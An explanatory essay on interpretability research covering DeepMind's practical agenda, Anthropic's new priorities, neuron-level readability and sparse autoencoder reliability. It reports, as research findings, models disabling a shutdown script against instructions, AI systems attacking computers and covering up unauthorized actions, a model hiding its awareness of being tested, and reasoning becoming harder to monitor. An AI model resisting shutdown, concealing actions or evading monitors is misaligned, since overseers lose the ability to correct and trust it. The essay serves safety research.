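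Its investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good illustration. The model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, using a command to request each new one. A message warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish them all. The model could prevent this by disabling the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

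A model sometimes kept working on its assigned problems instead of letting the computer shut down, which looks like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers could have examined its activations, but that was expensive for such a large model, so they started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt to say that shutting down came before everything else. After that the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

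The explanation may not hold for every model. Palisade, an AI safety research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions. The DeepMind team guesses that models trained mainly for programming may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it couldn't check this because it had no access to the models' internals.

The simple method worked partly because Gemini wrote down its reasoning. If a model reasons without writing, or writes something that doesn't match how it reached its decision, researchers need another source of evidence. By late 2026, this limitation had become one of Anthropic's main reasons for changing its interpretability work.

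### Anthropic's new priorities

In the statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey describes the team's earlier agenda as decomposing neural networks "into interpretable components and describing how these components interact to support behavior". SAEs and transcoders were the team's main tools for finding such components, and circuits are its descriptions of how they interact. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and the attribution graphs therefore came from this agenda. Over the past year, the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" towards the shorter-term safety work mentioned earlier.

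One of several reasons Lindsey gives is that developers may be losing the ability to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly and can detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write out.

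Another reason is that models have done damage. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. They also have to explain their findings to the public.

The team still works on basic science and SAEs. Its summary of current work lists monitoring and finding causes "alongside basic science of model cognition and generalization". In its regular research update in June 2026, Anthropic described a new kind of SAE, the turn-averaged SAE, and called SAEs "a valuable tool". SAEs are now one tool among several, which is roughly how the DeepMind team sees them too.

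*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a newer tool that shows what the changed priorities can lead to. The tool consists of two copies of a language model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as it does for an SAE, but the activation is encoded as text instead of a list of latents, so nobody has to label anything afterwards.

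Anthropic used these natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which removes the shortcut in the hidden-goal experiment.

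But the training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true. The first copy could be rewarded for a plausible but false description, as long as the second could rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. An SAE's latent is harder to read than a description, but researchers can calculate exactly how much it contributes to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

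### What short deadlines can miss

Critics of the practical approach worry that it will deprive the most important research of support. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that almost nobody can predict how they will be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years. Ngo later clarified that the harshest parts of the comment were about other kinds of safety research.

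Rohin Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Shah wanted Ngo to acknowledge that these people haven't given up on the problem. They disagree with Ngo about whether solving it requires a deep theory of intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of AI's progress and so helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers put this aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. Ngo admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

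The history of SAEs is a useful test of the argument. The DeepMind team aims to get a good signal on a new research direction within about two weeks. For curiosity-driven work, it recommends setting a time limit, looking for a proxy task at the end, and extending the limit no more than once if it finds none. In late 2022, Conjecture's researchers recovered artificial directions with an SAE but couldn't tell whether it worked on a language model. Strong results took most of another year, so a strict two-week limit would probably have ended the project.

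Nanda and colleagues actually allow more time for research with slow feedback, and let researchers continue if they see signs of progress, as Conjecture arguably did. But this leaves the difficult decision to the researcher's judgement. On the other side, the DeepMind team spent months after those strong results improving a measure that it couldn't interpret, and earlier practical tests might have prevented this.

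The team concedes that undirected research may well produce the greatest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. Their recommendation is about what the next researcher should do, given that many people in interpretability already prefer curiosity-driven work. The team is unsure whether full reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. The recommendation is weaker than it was in 2025, because Anthropic's team has also moved towards practical work.

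If very powerful AI is only a few years away, a tool that takes ten years to develop can't help make it safe. The team considers such short timelines plausible and expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. Someone who expects a longer wait, or a very different kind of AI, has more reason to pursue theory.

Some researchers still pursue full understanding because they think it has become easier. Cammarata argues that the outlook is much better than the field feared and that AI agents can now run many experiments on neurons and circuits. If Cammarata is right, the DeepMind team gave up on full understanding partly because it judged that goal by methods like SAEs. Potts argues more generally that major improvements in AI grow out of long study of how networks learn and behave. One of Potts's examples is the register token, an extra token that improved image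 transformers after researchers had examined the models' internals. Such examples support basic research, but they are weak evidence for any particular programme because a list of successes leaves out the programmes that failed.

Another criticism is that a field that rewards practical success may stop measuring understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) distinguishes how well a method helps people understand a model from how well it changes the model's behaviour. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. If interpretability methods have to beat ordinary tools that don't examine a model's internals, the methods that survive will be those that are best at changing behaviour. According to the essay, NLAs fail on both measures, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

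The warning about understanding is serious, but the verdict on NLAs goes too far, because agents did better with them than with other tools. Proxy tasks that require predictions also help keep the first score. A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted Thomas Kuhn in its support. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm wins acceptance by doing better than its competitors at solving a few problems that researchers consider urgent.

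A proxy task can still become a goal in itself. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review, supports the DeepMind team's approach but identifies this as the risk present in every part of it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only sentences such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that lies without announcing it. The team advises researchers to keep asking how success on the task could differ from success on the real problem, and to replace the task when they find such a difference.

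Lindsey's team handled the danger differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, it preferred to explore an interesting behaviour freely with whatever tools seemed promising, and to use an objective task mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this but doubt that most researchers could safely copy it.

### A different kind of engineering

The Gemini investigation was good engineering in the practical sense, because the researchers answered a useful question with few resources and no special infrastructure, and they tested the answer. Anthropic's faster shuffling system, by contrast, would have been equally good engineering even if SAEs had turned out to be useless.

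The two kinds of work can still help each other. Conmy and McDougall, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, also worked on Gemma Scope 2, a very large infrastructure project released the same month. The post supports building tools and datasets once researchers know what is holding them back, and it says that anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. What counts as a simple method therefore depends partly on what others have built and shared. The cost that worried Casper matters much more to whoever first trains an SAE than to someone who downloads it.

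The practical standard also avoids some of the conceptual problems raised in the previous section. Anthropic could use its direction for evaluation awareness without deciding whether it was one feature or eleven. But without a theory of why subtracting the direction worked, researchers have to test the method again on every new model, which gets harder as models get better at hiding that they recognise a test.

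## The view that neurons can be read directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought neurons were too tangled to study. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in an informal essay that the field had misread its evidence. His working hypothesis is that most neurons do something a person can understand. If so, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need a second network to untangle them.

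Cammarata helped spread the view he now rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. The essay begins by returning to that circuit.

### Cars among the dogs

In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He also has a simpler explanation for the famous neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's article about the essay, he found that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

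The superposition hypothesis could still hold without its first examples, since the tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained do store features in superposition. Cammarata's retraining experiment is a more serious challenge. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

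He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is good evidence that an image classifier can work without tangled neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which must represent far more than the categories of a photograph. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a contrary result for AlexNet, an even older image network. Explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which the activations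 vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's design, but he makes the stronger claim that even the original InceptionV1 wasn't tangled.

To support that claim, he retrained the original design and tracked how the least legible neurons he could find developed. They began responding to things related to what they already detected, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron in another model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

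This argument depends on the training history. With enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a trained neuron proves little. A record showing that the neuron acquired its triggers in the order the story describes is much better evidence.

Even if superposition is rare, neurons could be hard to read. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have perpendicular features that don't line up with its neurons. For example, two neurons might represent one feature as (0.7, 0.7) and another as (0.7, −0.7). These features are perpendicular, and there are no more features than neurons, yet both neurons respond to both features. Cammarata therefore needs direct evidence that the neurons of language models are readable.

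### Two poles and one main job

Many recent language models use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, which takes two weighted sums of its input where a ReLU neuron takes one. These are the gate, *g*, and the up value, *u*, and the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *u* is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. If *g* is −3, the activation is about 0.3 in size for either value of *u*. The gate largely determines whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the up value determines the sign.

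A neuron like this can respond to one thing with positive values and to another with negative ones. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that:

- roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
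- about 7 percent have two related jobs;
- about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These are percentages of poles, and each neuron has two. If the poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and in many of those neurons the two functions would differ. Interpreting a neuron therefore requires looking at the sign of its activation as well as its size.

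Cammarata gives no single rule for what counts as one job. Closely related idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two. The result also depends partly on how many weak activations the auditors consider. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the same era. When he considered only strong activations in the sets he had examined most closely, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He says he included a rough figure only because early reviewers felt lost without one.

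The tool used to interpret a neuron also affects the result. An automated tool reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each token. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The estimate is far more favourable than the earlier results for Anthropic's one-layer model and for GPT-2. Different standards may explain some of the gap, because Anthropic's rater also judged weak activations, though SAE latents did well on the same test. The models also differ greatly in size and design. A blind rating of Qwen's neurons alongside SAE latents from the same layers would be more informative than comparing percentages from separate studies.

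### Removing the weak activations

In November, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

The first test measured how many neurons the model needs at once. On each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. They didn't change a shared expert that processes every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3 percent of its range, so a description that covers only strong activations may account for most of that influence.

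inneratom-ai, outside researchers who posted their results in late November, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
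| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, which is still well above Goodfire's 7.8 percent. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, but choosing the strongest neurons from all of them together reduced this to 12 percent.

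The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert only legal text, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

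Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token. That is about 4,600 neurons in each of the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, while the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents at the layer they covered. The comparison is rough, because those SAEs didn't have to meet the same limit on loss and described a different part of the model. Explaining a single answer may also take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used this to trace circuits directly through neurons.

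### From examples to circuits

Tigges and colleagues also changed how they decide what a neuron does. Researchers usually compare the passages that activate it, but two passages can look unrelated even when the neuron has the same role in both. The team therefore traced each activation's subcircuit, which consists of its connections to the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output.

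The team then grouped similar subcircuits into modes. A neuron has two modes if one set of earlier neurons activates it on some texts and another set activates it on others, with different later neurons using its output in each case. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. Some were polysemantic, but they had few modes.

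Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines because a grouping method will find groups in almost anything, including arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Without these baselines, a small number of modes could reflect the method rather than the neurons.

To write the descriptions, the team used AI agents that could run experiments on each neuron. It then tested the descriptions in several ways:

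- **Detection.** A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these estimates in place of the missing neuron recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
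- **Synthesis.** A model wrote new text from the description, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of the three tests because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to, so even an overly broad label, like "stop" in the earlier example, would do well. Simulation is a better test because the estimates have to undo some of the increase in loss caused by removing the neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73 percent would mean that the estimates undid about 0.006.

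The descriptions might also predict a neuron's activity less accurately on unusual text than on familiar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used, and suggested testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. These tests matter for safety because people most want an explanation when a model does something unexpected.

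### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron adds a fixed vector **w**, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Its positive and negative poles therefore add vectors in opposite directions, along **w** and −**w**.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put these vectors into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced this method in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to an activation from an earlier layer, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The J-lens first estimates what the later layers will do to the activation.

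The Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly. The effect depends on the context, so the researchers averaged the tables over a thousand prompts, including the effects on later tokens. This gives one table, J, for each layer. The reading of an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W_U is the model's final table of weights, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later, in an average context.

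Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the final step treats the first as the score for "John" and the second as the score for "Mark". A neuron adds (0, 1), so reading it directly gives "Mark". But suppose the later layers also add to the first number for each unit in the second, adding 4 in half of contexts and 2 in the other half. The average is 3, so J turns (0, 1) into (3, 1), and the J-lens ranks "John" first.

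One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have almost nothing in common. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John, but the connection is obvious from the neuron's output. Whether the neuron has one function depends on what counts as a function, because it helps produce the same word for two different things.

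Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the kind of packing in which a neuron's output mixes unrelated features. But a neuron can still contribute to unrelated tasks at different times, as the John neuron does, so the finding doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single function.

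The J-lens also misses most of the model's representations. In its basic form it shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the model. Averaging can hide effects too. If a vector raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the others, the average is zero, so a second concept could go unnoticed. Shone and Dunlap guarded against mistakes by switching neurons off and checking whether the model changed as they expected.

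They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which answers one of the old objections to neurons. Another objection, about how models store facts, was partly right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

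In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

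The researchers also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped them see how. A developer who looked only at a model's answers could easily miss this.

### The reception

Cammarata's essay drew far more attention than most interpretability research. Media Monitor reported that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it during talks with Goodfire.

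Others were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's article of 19 October, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies theoretical approaches to AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

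Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was good but not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also said he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models.

Those results appeared three weeks later, so Potts's description of the work as a hunch is now out of date. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. inneratom-ai's counts make the problem of how neurons work together look larger in bigger models.

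The neuron results also cover only part of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also notes that VPD, which splits a model's weights into pieces, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If neurons stored many extra features, one might expect more pieces than neurons.

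If Linsefors is right, the case for SAEs depends on where researchers use them. Anthropic's first dictionaries broke down neuron activations, and reading the neurons directly might have been enough there. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons.

### Less training and more experiments

If this view is right, much of the engineering described earlier would be unnecessary for MLP layers. Neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, revive dead latents or split an SAE across hundreds of processors. Keeping all the neurons also avoids reconstruction error. Researchers still need to run the model on a great deal of text, record the activations and find useful examples.

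More of the work would go into testing explanations. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron has two poles, which makes about 918,000 poles to describe, close to the number of latents in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. At an assumed ten cents per description, describing them all would cost about $92,000. A team could save money by studying only the neurons involved in one behaviour. It might also reuse descriptions after fine-tuning, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models reuse functions their neurons had already learned.

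Cammarata expects AI agents to run many of these experiments. An agent can propose an explanation, write new passages to test it, switch the neuron off and revise the explanation when a prediction fails. Engineers would have to build systems that let thousands of agents run such tests without repeating the same mistake. For example, the tool that misread the Titanic neuron would have made the same error on every neuron that predicts the next word.

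Goodfire itself doesn't expect neurons to replace every other method. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, thinks MLPs are already fairly tractable but expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and something like the block-sparse featurizer for the residual stream. Both methods still require training.

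## Do larger dictionaries recover the model's own features?

The case for paying to train larger dictionaries depends on the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a large enough dictionary would recover a language model's own features. If they are wrong, a laboratory has no criterion for when to stop adding latents.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make the conjecture testable in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). SAEs have trouble meeting all three conditions, and the pressure for sparsity is one of the main causes.

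### How sparsity splits and absorbs features

Feature splitting happens when a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain it with an example about pets in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three perpendicular directions of length 1, and texts about dogs and texts about cats are equally common. A text about dogs has the activation pet + dog, or (1, 1, 0), and a text about cats has pet + cat, or (1, 0, 1).

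- With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat". It rebuilds both texts as (1, 0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. It fires on every text about pets, so a researcher would label it "pet".
- With two latents, one can point along pet + dog and the other along pet + cat. Both copies are now perfect, with one active latent per text. But no latent fires on all pets any more.
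- With three latents, the SAE could learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, as the model does. The copies are still perfect, but every text needs two active latents.

The usual sparsity penalty adds up the latents' values. On a dog text, the combined latent has a value of √2, or about 1.41, while separate "pet" and "dog" latents have values of 1 each, for a total of 2. The penalty therefore favors the combined latent, even when the SAE has room to learn all three features separately.

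The same reduction in the sparsity penalty explains feature absorption, the hidden exceptions in broad latents mentioned earlier. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "snake", and the word "snake" activates both. Two accurate latents would add 2 to the penalty on this word. If the snake latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct both with a penalty of 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. That latent still fires on "sofa" and "seven", so a reader can't tell from its strongest examples that it misses "snake".

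In both examples the SAE copies the activations perfectly and misdescribes the model. A low reconstruction error can't rule this out.

### Taking dictionaries apart

Leask and colleagues studied what a larger dictionary adds, using eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two of the Gemma Scope SAEs. In their first method, stitching, they insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE had missed, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller SAE, so it has to replace the corresponding latents there instead of being added to them.

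Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by how closely their decoder directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that phrase appeared. Larger dictionaries therefore do capture information that smaller ones miss, which is consistent with the engineering view.

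Larger SAEs also combine latents from smaller ones. Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. This larger SAE is sparser, but its latents are further from the model's six features.

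To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each. The meta-SAE broke the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

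This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share parts, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the rest might include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model's own Einstein direction might also lie close to its direction for scientists, because the two concepts often call for similar predictions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they didn't study dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

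### Same data, different seeds

If a model has one definite set of features, SAEs trained from different starting weights should find largely the same features. An SAE's starting weights are random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

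Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers matched the two SAEs' latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. When the researchers trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

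Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents. On Pythia, the overlap shrank as the dictionaries grew, which counts against the view that larger dictionaries converge on the model's own features. Researchers cannot identify the unshared latents from their labels. For example, one unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

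Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that a latent in one SAE had a close match in about 75 percent of the others on average. Around half the latents had a match in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth had one in 5 percent or fewer. These figures are higher partly because the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule was easier to satisfy, since it compared only decoder directions.

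Their more useful finding is that unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing stable latents damaged both much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that made up for the unstable latents firing less often. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

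Across seeds, the unstable latents pointed in different directions but occupied much of the same region of activation space, so they weren't just noise. To see whether SAEs could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. The directions they found for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can represent 20 overlapping directions in a plane equally well in many ways. The circle of weekdays described earlier has the same problem.

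More training data makes SAE latents more consistent, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the 500-million-token SAE was 2 percent after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent.

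Ghosh and colleagues also found that the SAEs trained on little data did almost as well as the reference on reconstruction and on several standard tests. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores while containing largely different latents, which raises the question of what the scores measure.

### What SAEBench measures

Most of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Besides reconstruction, its main tests are:

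- **Sparse probing.** For a concept such as a person's profession, the test finds the one latent, or the few, that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, and trains a classifier on them. A high score means that a few latents carry most of the information.
- **Automated interpretability.** A language model writes and tests labels for the latents, as described earlier.
- **RAVEL.** The test tries to change one fact about something without changing others. For example, it might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.
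- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier has learned to confuse two things, such as being a doctor and being male. The test removes the latents most associated with the irrelevant one and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** The test removes the latents linked to one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.

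Other tests look for specific problems, including absorption. But none can compare latents with a language model's own features, because nobody has a list of those features. The best available check is to run the tests on something with no meaningful features and see whether the scores fall sharply.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of each model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE and predicted which tokens they fired on.

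In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random transformers, especially the larger ones. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. A random transformer has learned nothing, but the same word still produces related activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "file" and a language model can describe it correctly. The scores did differ between the trained and randomised versions of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer.

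Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random models they still responded to only one token or a few, a difference the interpretability scores didn't reflect. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that SAEs on a trained GPT-2 had a large set of latents that stayed stable across seeds. On a random GPT-2 that set collapsed, even though many of the latents still had accurate descriptions. So the random-model results show that high interpretability scores don't prove that an SAE has found learned features, but they don't show that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

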